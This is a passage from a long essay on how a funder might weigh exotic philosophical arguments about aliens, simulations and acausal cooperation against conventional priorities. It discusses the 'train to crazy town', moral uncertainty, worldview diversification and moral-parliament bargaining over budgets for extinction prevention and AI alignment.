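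A cluster thinker often demands more robust support for stranger actions, which Karnofsky calls regression to normality. This makes her slow to accept strange ideas that are true. Karnofsky admits that he first saw longtermists' views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but came to regard them as extremely important after learning how much research supported them. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions easy to criticize. But he expects most new ideas to be flawed at first, so acting on one quietly may do harm, while promoting it openly lets others test and improve it. A director who funds work because of an exotic argument therefore has good reason to publish her calculation.

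### Testing a recommendation

She can test a recommendation by varying each premise within the range she finds credible and noting where the advice changes. In the simple comparison, preventing an AI takeover is worth more than preventing extinction if the share of our space that aliens would take, multiplied by how well they would use it, exceeds the value of what the AI would create. If aliens would take 70% and the AI would create nothing, preventing takeover is worth more as long as aliens do any net good. If the AI's future would be half as good as ours, aliens must use space at least 71% as well as we would. Someone who expects misaligned AI to create something of value therefore needs to be much more confident that aliens would use space well to reach the same conclusion.

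She should then look for the next consideration that would reverse the result, perhaps by paying a critic to find one. Here, evidence that alien civilizations cause great suffering would reverse it. If several searches each turn up another reversal, she should expect more and treat the direction of the effect as unknown. If they turn up only considerations that change the size of the effect, she can be more confident about its direction.

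Agreement between models is useful only if one could be wrong without the others being wrong too. If each estimate were 7 with an error spread of 5, it would take 25 independent estimates to match a single one with a spread of 1 and raise the median to 3,000. If the estimates shared half of their error variance, no number of them could raise the median much above 3. Finnveden and Riché both get their high figures by counting copies, so their agreement adds little for someone who doubts that step.

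Finally, she can prefer actions that look good under several models. Alignment work is valuable whether or not aliens exist, and it may also protect people alive today. Containing a misaligned AI is less robust because its value in Riché's model depends entirely on aliens.

Robust options may be mediocre, however. Suppose the director has three projects and two models.

| | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 |
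|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 |
| Project C | 4 | 4 |

Project C is the only one with any value under both models. But if returns are constant and A and B don't undo each other's work, giving half the money to each is worth 5 under either model, so she should not fund C. Elliott Thornley's essay, which won the competition, uses similar reasoning against cluelessness. If an option isn't the best under any probability in the set, some random mixture of the others is better under all of them, so even a clueless person can sometimes reject it. Clifton replied that being the best under one probability is weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one probability and terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

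There may also be no robust option. For any action, someone can imagine a model in which it does harm, so the director has to restrict the test to models she finds credible. If she accepts DiGiovanni's argument in full, even an action that passes under all of those models may be no better for the universe as a whole. She could still have reasons to act that don't depend on knowing what aliens or simulators would do, such as a duty to protect people alive today.

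## Deciding how far to follow an argument

Even an argument that passes these tests may lead to a recommendation the director finds absurd. Suppose she can't find a flaw in Riché's argument that preventing extinction loses about three quarters of its long-term value. If she accepted it, she would move 24 of her 40 units for preventing extinction to alignment. In a stronger version of the argument, aliens would use the space slightly better than we would, so human extinction would be good for the universe as a whole.

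### The train to crazy town

The image of a train to crazy town comes from *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in January 2021. Cotra was then studying how Open Philanthropy should divide its money between long-term and near-term causes. She described the foundation's longtermists as trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers, and its near-term staff as trying to be the best utilitarian economists. In her account, the near-term staff get off the train when philosophy leads to a strange conclusion and requires them to give up all their other goals. The longtermists stay on until existential risk is the only priority, and Cotra added that there might be further stops.

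The near-term staff gave some weight to future people. They funded Target Malaria, an ambitious plan to eradicate the disease, partly because it would protect later generations. But they were unwilling to let one philosophical argument displace everything else they valued.

Cotra was more prepared to stake everything on Bostrom's astronomical waste argument before she thought about the later stops. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, she says that the reasoning eventually took her somewhere weirder than she was comfortable with, which gave her more sympathy for people who had felt the same discomfort one stop earlier and made her more willing to listen to her own. Her change of mind makes it harder for a longtermist who gets off at the next stop to dismiss people who got off earlier, though it doesn't reveal an error in the case for longtermism.

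Carlsmith suggests that longtermism, which critics often call too weird, may not be weird enough by the standards of the reasoning behind it. The same reasoning can also lead us to prioritize infinite payoffs, or agents across a huge universe whose choices mirror ours. A longtermist who stops at the finite future of our own region of the universe therefore has to explain why she trusted the reasoning that far and no further.

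Carlsmith also has doubts about the train image. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a train suggests a single line to one destination, with stops in a fixed order. But the arguments branch, and someone who rejects longtermism may still have to deal with several of them. He prefers a colleague's image of a wilderness, where people can explore in many directions and get lost. The train image also places each person at a particular stop, although people can find an argument interesting and give it some credence without acting on it.

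### Riding to the end

One policy is to accept whatever follows from the premises you believe. A director who did this would move the 24 units, and if she believed the premises of the stronger version, she would welcome extinction. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, aliens who used the space 1% better than we would could add the equivalent of 10²² lives, over a trillion times the number of people alive today.

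Following an argument all the way to its end is appealing. Carlsmith points out that discovering something strange but true can be a significant contribution, and that people who refuse to consider strange truths may do harm while trying to help. But this policy assumes that the argument has an end.

*The Last Stop on the Crazy Train* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) lists several arguments with competing conclusions. Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If there is a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance that atoms are conscious, and each would then have 1/10¹⁰ of a person's capacity for welfare, Earth's atoms matter as much in expectation as 10³⁰ people. If every combination of neurons that could support a mind has a separate mind, a human brain might contain 2 to the power of 86 billion minds. And if some religion is right about an eternal afterlife, converting people may have infinite value. Each of these arguments could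 justify spending the director's whole budget, but on different things.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that we should be longtermists, because people in the far future will be better able to promote whatever turns out to matter. One commenter replied that this just moves each strange conclusion into the future. Another pointed out that in many such frameworks the existence of people is bad on balance, which would make a large future the worst outcome. The case for longtermism also gives the director little reason to prevent extinction in particular if alien civilizations would develop similar knowledge and technology, because they could then promote whatever matters without us.

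### Refusing the conclusion

The blogger Scott Alexander takes the opposite approach. In a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, quoted by Carlsmith, he imagines MacAskill proving that Alexander's own moral commitments require him to have his eyes pecked out by seagulls. He says he would not do it, and would switch to other axioms. If every set of axioms led to something terrible when extended to infinity, he would refuse to extend them.

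It can be rational to reject an argument without knowing which premise is false. Suppose the director is 99% sure that human extinction would not be good. If the stronger version of the alien argument is valid, its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, so she can give at most a 1% chance to all the premises being true.

Alexander's policy is less useful for the original version. Losing three quarters of the long-term value of preventing extinction is surprising but not monstrous, because the lives of people alive today still count in full. So the policy doesn't settle whether the director should move the 24 units. The policy also depends on what a person already finds unacceptable, and some people would object to sending money to strangers abroad while their neighbours need help.

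People can reject the philosophy and still take AI risk seriously. In *Getting on a different train*, Peter McLaughlin notes that Alexander has repeatedly said concern about AI risk is logically independent of longtermism.

### Distrusting arguments one cannot refute

Alexander also wrote an essay on *epistemic learned helplessness*, which means learning to doubt one's own judgement about difficult questions. Someone with this attitude does not accept an argument just because she can't refute it. In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) warns that people who always accept arguments they can't refute are at the mercy of anyone who argues better.

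The better someone is at finding mistakes, the less they need to distrust a startling argument they can't refute. Suppose one in a hundred startling arguments is sound, and the director misses the flaw in 20% of the unsound ones. Out of a hundred arguments, she would fail to refute the sound one and about 20 others, so an argument she can't refute has only about a 5% chance of being sound. If she gives Riché's argument that much credence, less than one unit of money should move. If she hires specialists who miss the flaw in only 1% of unsound arguments and they find none, the chance rises to about 50%, and about nine units should move. Her distrust is therefore a reason to have the argument checked before deciding whether to act on it.

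She should apply the same distrust to the arguments behind her present budget. As with bracketing, if she sets aside reasoning about distant galaxies, she also loses much of the long-term case for preventing extinction. She can still say that extinction would kill eight billion people, but she would need to decide whether that alone justifies 40 units.

### Thinking freely and acting cautiously

Carlsmith's policy is to put serious effort into working out where strange arguments lead, but to be much slower to act on them when the stakes are high. He is most cautious when an argument conflicts with common-sense values or seems clever but brittle. He treats a strange conclusion as a clue that there is something to learn. Before redirecting resources, he wants to feel that he really understands the idea and is convinced by it.

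Chappell gives another reason to separate belief from action. When he teaches students about eating meat or giving to charity, their reasoning is obviously biased because they feel they have to defend what they already do. He thinks they would make more moral progress if they felt free to admit they are not yet doing as much as they should.

Under Carlsmith's policy, the director would fund a study of the alien argument and leave most of her extinction budget alone. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is a red flag about a philosophy if it implies that nuclear war wouldn't be bad. She might still move a few units to alignment, because that work also looks good on more ordinary grounds. Carlsmith observes that many longtermists already reason this way when they choose projects such as reducing the risk of pandemics and great-power war.

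He admits that caution can mean acting on a true conclusion far too late, and that the right action may not feel convincing or look good from other points of view. The director can estimate the loss from each mistake using the same assumption about diminishing returns as before. If Riché's argument is right and she keeps the even split, she does only as much good as she could have done with 14 fewer units. If it is wrong and she moves the 24 units, the equivalent loss is 16 units. The two mistakes are about equally bad, so caution has no large advantage in a decision like this one. Caution matters more when an action would be irreversible or would harm someone.

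### Whether there is a principled exit

McLaughlin doubts that anyone who boards the train can get off on principle, because each stop follows from the same premises as the one before. He was responding to the writer Sam Atis, who had asked which principles determine when to get off. Atis accepts several of utilitarianism's uncomfortable conclusions but balks at a case devised by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. In it, a button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling the total amount of well-being, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected value by 1.02. After ten presses, expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is about one in 840.

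His argument draws on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen. Many people want a moral theory to satisfy three conditions:

- It can compare any two options, which Cowen calls *universal domain*.
- Scale always matters, so additional well-being never becomes practically irrelevant.
- Well-being cannot outweigh everything else, however much of it is at stake.

Cowen argues that no theory can satisfy all three. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except total well-being. A might, for example, respect people's rights and spare them from torture. Suppose we then add happy lives to B one at a time. If their combined value grows without limit, it will eventually exceed any finite advantage of A. If their combined value has a limit, the value of each further life must shrink rapidly towards zero.

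A slow decline in the value of each extra life isn't enough to cap the total. If the first life is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the total grows without limit, passing 10 after about 12,000 lives and 20 after about 270 million. If each life is worth half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2, but the 51st life is worth less than a quadrillionth of the first. Nobody who thinks saving millions of people is much better than saving thousands can accept such a steep decline.

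McLaughlin sees this as a recipe for absurd conclusions. One starts with an obvious choice and keeps adding tiny amounts of pleasure, pain or probability to the worse option, spread over time, space or possible worlds. Several exotic arguments have this structure. Tomasik adds up the effects of one good deed across 10²² simulated copies, and in the evidentialist's wager, small benefits from a million correlated agents add up.

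MacAskill answers Cowen by appealing to moral uncertainty. He argues that if a theory leads to absurd results, we should give it less credence and find a compromise between several theories. McLaughlin replies that a method for combining theories also has to compare options, so utilitarianism can dominate the result whenever its stakes are large enough. A commenter on his essay objected that this doesn't follow if some theories only rank options, or if their stakes can't be compared. But a method that accommodates such theories may be unable to compare every pair of options, so it may not satisfy universal domain.

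The possible replies differ in which assumption they reject.

| Reply | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Ride to the end | The condition that well-being cannot outweigh everything else |
| Put a limit on the total value of well-being | The condition that scale always matters |
| Treat some values as incomparable | Universal domain |
| Limit which small benefits can be added together | The assumption that rankings are consistent |
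| Give some wrongs infinite weight | The assumption that A's advantage is finite |
| Refuse the conclusion, as Alexander does | The demand to follow a general theory wherever it leads |
| Distrust arguments one cannot refute | The assumption that failing to find a flaw is a good reason to believe |
| Think freely and act cautiously | The assumption that one must act on every conclusion one finds plausible |

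Another commenter suggested limiting which benefits can be added together. This would probably mean either allowing circular preferences or letting the ranking of two options depend on what else is available. McLaughlin doubts that any plausible ban on infinite weights would cover enough of the difficult cases.

He prefers to reject universal domain, and is over 60% confident that something like this is right. On his view, utilitarian reasoning is a model that works in some contexts, such as comparing charities with measured results, and fails in others. He thinks no principle determines exactly where it stops working, but he borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that it can still be principled to insist on drawing a line somewhere.

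This is enough for the director to resist the stronger version of the alien argument. She can say that the lives of everyone on Earth are not comparable with a slightly better use of distant galaxies, so she doesn't have to welcome the loss of those lives, however many galaxies are involved. It helps her less with the 24 units, because both of her causes protect people alive today as well as the long-term future. She still has to compare the two causes, and McLaughlin offers no method for that beyond judgement.

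### Speculation that adds options

Chappell proposes treating strange arguments differently depending on what we would do if we followed them. He welcomes speculation that expands our options and protects against a wider range of moral disasters. He would limit to academic discussion any speculation that tends to narrow our options or expose us to greater losses. His examples include gambling with the world's existence, putting people into machines that give them pleasant experiences, and stealing or killing for a good cause.

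Chappell recalls a prominent longtermist who said he would take the gamble in Hurka's case, and who later went to prison after gambling with his customers' deposits. People who calculate that breaking a norm will do good are usually wrong, often because they want to break it, and they can't tell by introspection whether they are an exception. He therefore asks whether common sense would recognize the exception, as it does when someone lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Common sense contains information that explicit models leave out. It also affects how other people react, and so how much the action damages one's reputation.

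He argues that appealing to moral rules instead of consequences would not solve the problem, because most people who believe in such rules think that high enough stakes can override them. Protection against violence comes instead from the well-supported belief that it would be counterproductive. Someone can therefore think that AI might kill everyone without concluding that she should attack the people building it.

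The distinction makes some exotic arguments easy to judge. Research on AI systems that can compromise with distant civilizations adds an option. Oesterheld's hypothetical argument for sabotaging peace between nuclear powers would license serious harm, so it should be discussed but not acted on.

The alien argument is harder to classify, because whether it narrows future options depends on whose options count. If the director uses new money to study how to contain a misaligned AI, she adds protection against a disaster that few people have considered. If she takes the money from pandemic preparedness instead, she weakens protection against another disaster, one that would close off every human option. For the universe as a whole, however, the alien argument makes a misaligned AI the greater threat to future options.

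The test of common sense doesn't settle the matter either. A foundation that funds less pandemic research breaks no moral norm, since nobody objects to the many foundations that fund none. But it would go against common sense for the director to justify the cut by saying that human extinction matters less because aliens would replace us. Chappell's distinction clearly rules out helping to cause extinction or obstructing people who are trying to prevent it, but the director has to rely on the quality of the evidence when deciding whether to change her budget.

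### When common sense was wrong

Rejecting strange conclusions is not a safe default. Chappell points out that unreflective deference to conventional opinion helped sustain slavery, homophobia and factory farming. He says it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours were the first generation whose conventional moral views were perfect. Carlsmith adds that what seems like common sense to us and our peers would often have seemed radical in other times and places.

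These examples count heavily against Alexander's policy if people use it to avoid thinking. They count less against Carlsmith's, which at least requires them to investigate. But a slave owner who considered abolition with an open mind and waited until he felt fully convinced would have gone on harming the people he enslaved, who had no say in how long he took.

Chappell's list includes only cases where convention was wrong. A fair test would also count the strange moral arguments that people were right to ignore, which are easier to forget. His examples also differ from many exotic arguments. Reformers asked others to protect slaves, gay people and farm animals, who plainly existed, and their case did not depend on tiny probabilities or guesses about distant civilizations.

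Concern for AI systems that might be able to suffer resembles these cases, although it is much harder to tell whether such a system suffers than whether a pig does. The alien argument resembles them less, because it would give less weight to a danger facing people we know exist on the grounds of what unknown beings might do after those people were gone. Past moral failures give the director good reason to investigate whether she is neglecting someone, but much less reason to withdraw protection from people she already knows are at risk.

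## Dividing resources between worldviews

The director's budget is already a compromise. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI safety work does vastly more good per dollar than bednets, so longtermist calculations don't explain why she gives 20 units to people alive today. She does so because she takes seriously an outlook on which she shouldn't decide everything by such calculations. Worldview diversification means giving each credible outlook a share of the budget, so she has to decide whether an exotic cosmic argument should get one too.

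### How Open Philanthropy came to divide its money

Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set out the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs may be about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty, and are often hard to separate.

Karnofsky's main example was chickens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages seemed to provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a person's year matters 10 to 100 times as much, they still do 100 to 1,000 times as much. If hens don't matter, the campaigns do no good. The true ratio is unlikely to fall in the narrow range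 where both causes deserve similar support, which seems to favour funding only one. Karnofsky also granted that a philanthropist has less reason than an investor to hedge, since failing to do good has no penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

Karnofsky nevertheless favoured dividing the money, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that, beyond a certain point, spending ten times as much on a cause would achieve only about twice as much. For example, if a fixed sum achieves 5 units of good when spent on the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit when spent on any other, then spreading ten such sums evenly achieves 14 units (5 + 9), while spending all ten on the best achieves 10. But if the best worldview's projects were more than nine times as good as the others', spending everything on them would achieve more than an even split. He acknowledged that the argument works only when worldviews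 have reasonably similar expected value.

In another argument, Karnofsky imagined worldviews as the outlooks of different people, who negotiate before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others should fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. He guessed that the rich person's own cause would then achieve about half as much as it could have, while the others' causes would gain enormously. He also wanted staff who could work in many fields, in case the organization changed its mind. He did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

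In a January 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to recommend at least 50% for longtermist work and roughly 10% for "straightforward charity", which it wanted to support without relying on exotic or speculative claims.

The organization is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving now considers the strongest argument for dividing money between worldviews to be that they may be *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing what they value. It therefore generally sets shares by how credible each worldview seems overall, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any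 single standard.

Coefficient Giving's actual spending is harder to interpret as a set of credences. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts that year's grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of its 2026 giving. Coefficient Giving then raised the amount from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that total giving was on track for $2 billion, which would make the share for GiveWell's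 recommendations about half.

Coefficient Giving calls that jump a one-off surge, made mostly because it expects much more money to be available later, so the jump does not mean that its leaders found one worldview five times as credible. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, also sees GiveWell's safer grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification. But Otis Reid, who leads its global health work, thinks ordinary cost-effectiveness comparisons already capture those grants' advantages. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a 2026 forum thread, a participant asked whether the organization publishes its split between worldviews, and nobody there supplied one.

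### Weighting each view by its stakes

The main alternative to this policy is *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, which treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. For each option, it multiplies the stakes under each moral view by one's credence in that view, then chooses the option with the highest total.

Suppose the director gives 50% credence to a near-term worldview, 45% to a longtermist one and 5% to an exotic one, on which the most important task is to build AI that cooperates with distant civilizations. On a common scale, a unit of money spent on each view's top cause is worth 1, 1,000 and 10 million respectively if that view is right. Multiplying these values by her credences gives 0.5, 450 and 500,000. The table shows how different rules would divide 100 units.

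| Rule | Near-term | Longtermist | Exotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize, with constant returns | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Maximize, with each doubling of spending equally valuable | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 99.91 |
| Treat the stakes as equal, with constant returns | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat the stakes as equal, with each doubling equally valuable | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Divide in proportion to credence | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Even with diminishing returns, therefore, the other two views receive almost nothing. The second row shows funding in proportion to each cause's weighted importance, as in the director's earlier budgets. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money achieves twice as much implies slightly milder diminishing returns, and would give the exotic view 99.996 units. Under the second row's assumption, her credence in the exotic view would have to fall to about one in 400,000 for that view to receive only 5 units.

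The exotic view might run out of useful projects before the budget is spent. If its whole field could absorb only 5 units, the maximizer would spend the other 95 elsewhere. Such a limit may be realistic for research on how AI systems should treat distant civilizations, but this protection for other work would disappear as the field grew.

To the maximizer, the proportional split appears to give up about 95% of the available expected value if returns are constant. But that figure depends on the common scale, and Open Philanthropy showed that the choice of scale can easily reverse a result. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to a view on which a chicken matters 1% as much as a person, and 90% to a view on which chickens don't matter. If she measures everything in human lives, a chicken counts for 0.1% of a person in expectation, which is enough for animal work to dominate. If she measures everything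 in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so human work dominates.

Treating the stakes as equal avoids choosing between the two scales, but it is also a choice. If returns are constant, equal stakes mean that every unit goes to the near-term view, because it has the highest credence. She gets the 50/45/5 split only if both assumptions hold or she has another reason to adopt proportional shares.

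### Chappell's case for dividing among subagents

In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell says that maximizing expected choiceworthiness may suit ideal agents but is too risky for people. He would instead divide resources among imaginary subagents, each guided by one credible worldview, roughly in proportion to its credibility. One could focus on shrimp, another on the long-term future and another on human welfare today. The overall split would not be optimal by any subagent's standards, but Chappell thinks it makes sense once we allow for mistakes in our reasoning, including about how fast returns diminish.

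A proportional split protects the director against misjudging the stakes. If she estimated the exotic view's stakes at 10 million when they were really 10, the second rule in the table would give that view 99.9 units instead of 0.1. A proportional split would give it 5 either way. She can misjudge credences too, but a credence can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of stakes can be wrong by any factor. Shrinking the estimate towards a prior would also reduce the danger, but she would still have to choose the prior.

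Chappell also applies the argument to conventional priorities. If a strange view is credible and its stakes are very high, giving it no resources is a serious risk too. By giving the strange view a 5% share, the director avoids both ignoring it and devoting almost everything to it.

One commenter objected that carefully modelling diminishing returns could justify diversification in a more principled way. Another replied that almost all donors in effective altruism give too little to noticeably reduce a cause's cost-effectiveness. Neither point justifies the 5-unit share in the example, since nearly everything goes to the exotic view whether returns are constant or diminishing. So Chappell's case has to rest on distrust of the calculation itself. He admits that setting shares by credence alone is somewhat arbitrary, and that he does not know a good way to account for stakes without letting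 one view dominate.

As a compromise, the director could multiply each credence by one plus the number of zeros in the stakes, which would give the three causes about 19, 67 and 15 units of resources. But if she used a unit of value a tenth as large, each of the stakes would gain a zero and the split would become about 27, 61 and 12, even though nothing about the causes had changed.

### Where to draw the boundaries

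A funder that commits to giving worldviews proportional shares must still decide what counts as one worldview. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* argues that, within near-term giving, a funder would have to discount the benefits to animals about a thousandfold to keep animal welfare from dominating. Reserving a separate share for helping humans prevents this, but the funder has to justify why humans should get one.

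Chappell's *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024) argues that a focus on the near term can't be the explanation, because it may favour vast numbers of shrimp over poor people. He proposes replacing the usual buckets with three others: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. Global health would belong in the second, because healthy people are likely to improve the world in many ways that nobody can predict in detail. The choice between the second and third would depend largely on how much one trusts explicit estimates of expected value.

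A critic replied that this would change global health work more than Chappell suggested. A funder who wanted to increase humanity's capacities might favour people with more ability to contribute, and so stop helping those in extreme poverty. Chappell answered that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that this probably outweighs any difference in what people can later contribute. Another critic said that many people value saving human lives, whatever those lives go on to produce. Chappell doubts that anyone can justify valuing lifesaving separately from the welfare it provides, but a director who disagrees could give that outlook its own share of resources.

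His boundaries matter because they would put most exotic arguments among the long shots, where these arguments would compete with work on AI and pandemics and get no guaranteed amount. Under the three-way split in the example, by contrast, an exotic view gets 5 units even if everyone funding long shots thinks its projects are poor.

### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that someone uncertain about morality could imagine a *moral parliament*. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what to do. The director's parliament would have 50 delegates for the near-term view, 45 for the longtermist view and 5 for the exotic view.

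Simple majority voting would work badly here because it would give the 5 exotic delegates as much voting power as the 45 longtermists. The near-term delegates can reach the 51 votes a proposal needs by joining with either group, while those two groups have only 50 votes between them. Bostrom suggested that delegates negotiate as if each proposal's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, even though the most popular proposal would actually win. Every vote would then have some value in bargaining.

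A bargaining rule named after the mathematician John Nash gives a simple result. Suppose each group cares only about its own budget, and everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree. If *n*, *l* and *e* are the units for the near-term, longtermist and exotic views, the rule chooses the split with the largest value of

*n*^0.5 × *l*^0.45 × *e*^0.05

where the exponents are the credences. With 100 units to divide, the answer is 50, 45 and 5, even if returns are constant. Multiplying the exotic view's stakes by 10 million multiplies the score of every possible split by the same amount, so the best split stays the same. This gives the director a reason for proportional shares that needs no common scale of value.

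Bargaining can also do better than separate budgets. Suppose some AI safety work is 80% as good as the near-term view's favourite cause by near-term standards, and 80% as good as the longtermists' favourite by theirs. If the two groups spend their pooled 95 units on it, each gets what it considers 76 units' worth of good, instead of 50 and 45. The exotic delegates might give up some of their money for a promise that this work will also cover how AI systems treat the values of others. Everyone gains if the other delegates lose little by agreeing to this.

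The research organization Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that automates such comparisons. A user chooses worldviews, assigns delegates, rates how well projects serve each worldview and applies one of several rules, including Nash bargaining and maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder lets the user vary how fast returns diminish and how averse she is to risk. These tools make it easy to see which assumption most affects an allocation, but the user must still supply the credences and the ratings. With the director's numbers, changing only the rule can change the exotic share from 5 units to nearly 100.

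### Admitting a view and limiting its share

Chappell would give a share of resources only to credible worldviews, and he thinks judgements of credibility should respond to evidence and argument. A worldview can't get a share just because someone made up a large number. Karnofsky considered a worldview plausible partly because intelligent people still disagreed about it after hearing the arguments, and because he could imagine deciding on further reflection that it was the best one. ECL might meet that standard, since informed people both accept and reject the detailed arguments for it, but a threat from an imagined simulator would not.

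Proportional shares limit the damage from any one view if the director misjudges it. But twenty worthless views with 5 units each would use up the whole budget. She should therefore make her credences add up to 100%, so that each new view takes its share from the others.

This also means that splitting a view into variants doesn't get it more money. If she divides the exotic view's 5% among ten versions, each gets 0.5 units and the total stays the same. Other rules, such as equal shares, are easier to exploit. Open Philanthropy originally distinguished four worldviews by whether they were longtermist and whether they included animals. Equal shares would have given the two longtermist versions 50% of the money. But the organization decided that those two had nearly the same practical implications and treated them as one, which would have reduced longtermism's equal share to 33%.

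Minimum grants create a similar problem. A funder may need to spend, say, 3 units on any worldview to hire someone who can find good projects. Ten versions of the exotic view would then get 30 units in total. The director can prevent this by applying the minimum to the whole family of exotic views. Chappell advises separating subagents only when there is a tension in principle between different kinds of values. Simulation, alien and acausal arguments don't meet that condition just because their conclusions differ.

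### Letting views trade

Fixed shares can waste unusual opportunities. Open Philanthropy imagines a funder who values a year of a chicken's life at 0.5% of a year of a person's and is dividing $100 million between cage-free campaigns and global health. Each dollar spent on the campaigns improves 1,000 chicken-years, worth 5 human years, while global health work usually improves one human year for $500. She then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. This is 1,000 times as good as her usual global health grants but less than half as good as the campaigns, so she would reject it if she only maximized total value. Open Philanthropy finds it intuitive to fund the treatment anyway, because it is an extraordinary opportunity on one credible view and funding it sacrifices only an ordinary amount of good on another.

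Trades can achieve this without abandoning the shares. In a year when long-term work has an exceptional opportunity, the near-term budget could lend it 10 units in return for 12 later. Both sides gain if near-term opportunities will be about as good when the loan is repaid. The exotic view could make similar deals, but the director should insist on repayment in money. If the exotic view could repay with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, the terms of trade would depend on the same calculation that proportional shares were meant to contain.

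### Balancing one budget or everyone's

Chappell also says that someone who wants society to have a balanced portfolio may do best by putting all her own money into a neglected cause. A commenter on *The train to crazy town* suggested that this could apply to large funders too, since even Coefficient Giving spends only about 0.001% of the world's economic output each year.

When a funder adjusts for what others fund, even a view that she thinks deserves a small share can end up with her whole budget. Suppose the director has 100 units and thinks 5% of her community's 10,000 units should go to the exotic view, which nobody else funds. The gap is 500 units, so all 100 of hers should go there. She again spends everything on a view to which she gives 5% credence, this time without any claim about enormous stakes. If ten funders of her size reason the same way, they will spend 1,000 units on the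 exotic view, twice what they wanted.

Her near-term share could fall to zero for the same reason. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimates that 50% of the money moved by effective-giving organizations went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks and 10% to animal welfare. If she wanted 20% of that community's money to help people alive today, the 50% going to global health would already exceed her target.

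Balancing society's portfolio makes sense if she knows what others fund and can coordinate with them. But she still sets the target using her own credences, and others may neglect a view because they have good reasons to reject it. She could limit the adjustment, for instance by letting neglect at most double a view's share, which would limit the exotic view to 10 units. That limit would be arbitrary, but it would keep one disputed judgement from determining the whole allocation.

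### Exotic arguments within longtermism

The alien argument does not need its own share of the resources. Someone who accepts it can have the same values as a longtermist who rejects it, including the goal of the best possible long-term future. They disagree about what would happen to empty space. The director can assign a probability to the argument's claim about empty space and use it to divide the 80 units she already spends on extinction and alignment.

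Suppose she gives Riché's argument 20% credence. If it is right, preventing extinction has 75% less long-term value, so she should reduce her estimate of that value by 15% (20% of 75%). She then moves about 3 units from preventing extinction to alignment, leaving 37 and 43 respectively.

Giving the alien view a separate share would produce a worse answer. With 20% of the long-term money, the alien view would have 16 units and the conventional view 64. If the conventional share were divided evenly, the alien share would all go to alignment, because preventing extinction would already have more money than the alien view supports. The totals would be 32 for preventing extinction and 48 for alignment, so 8 units would have moved instead of 3. If the conventional share were then changed to 40 units for preventing extinction and 24 for alignment, to restore an even split overall, the alien argument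 would have no effect. Separate shares work best when the views favor different causes. If the views disagree about how to divide money between the same two causes, effort can be wasted as spending from one share offsets spending from the other.

If the director set the near-term and longtermist shares by how credible she finds each worldview, a simulation argument does not change those shares merely by lowering the stakes of far-future work. Even on Tomasik's estimates, far-future work stays far ahead by longtermist standards. The argument would move the 80 longtermist units to people alive today only if she became convinced that helping them did more total good. It could also reduce the longtermist share if it made her doubt longtermism as a way of reasoning.

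ECL is harder to place because it depends on evidential decision theory. The director could use the evidentialist's wager to set its budget only if evidential and causal decision theory share a scale of value. If she doubts that they do, she has some reason to give ECL a small share of her long-term budget. A 5% share would be 4 of the 80 units, twice what she now spends on how AI systems treat distant civilizations. Her estimate of how many such civilizations exist would affect which projects she funded with those 4 units but would not increase the total.

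## Choosing whether to act now, investigate or wait

Once the director has set aside the 4 units for ECL, she could spend them immediately, pay for a study first, or leave the question to people who will understand it better than she does.

### Leaving the question to wiser successors

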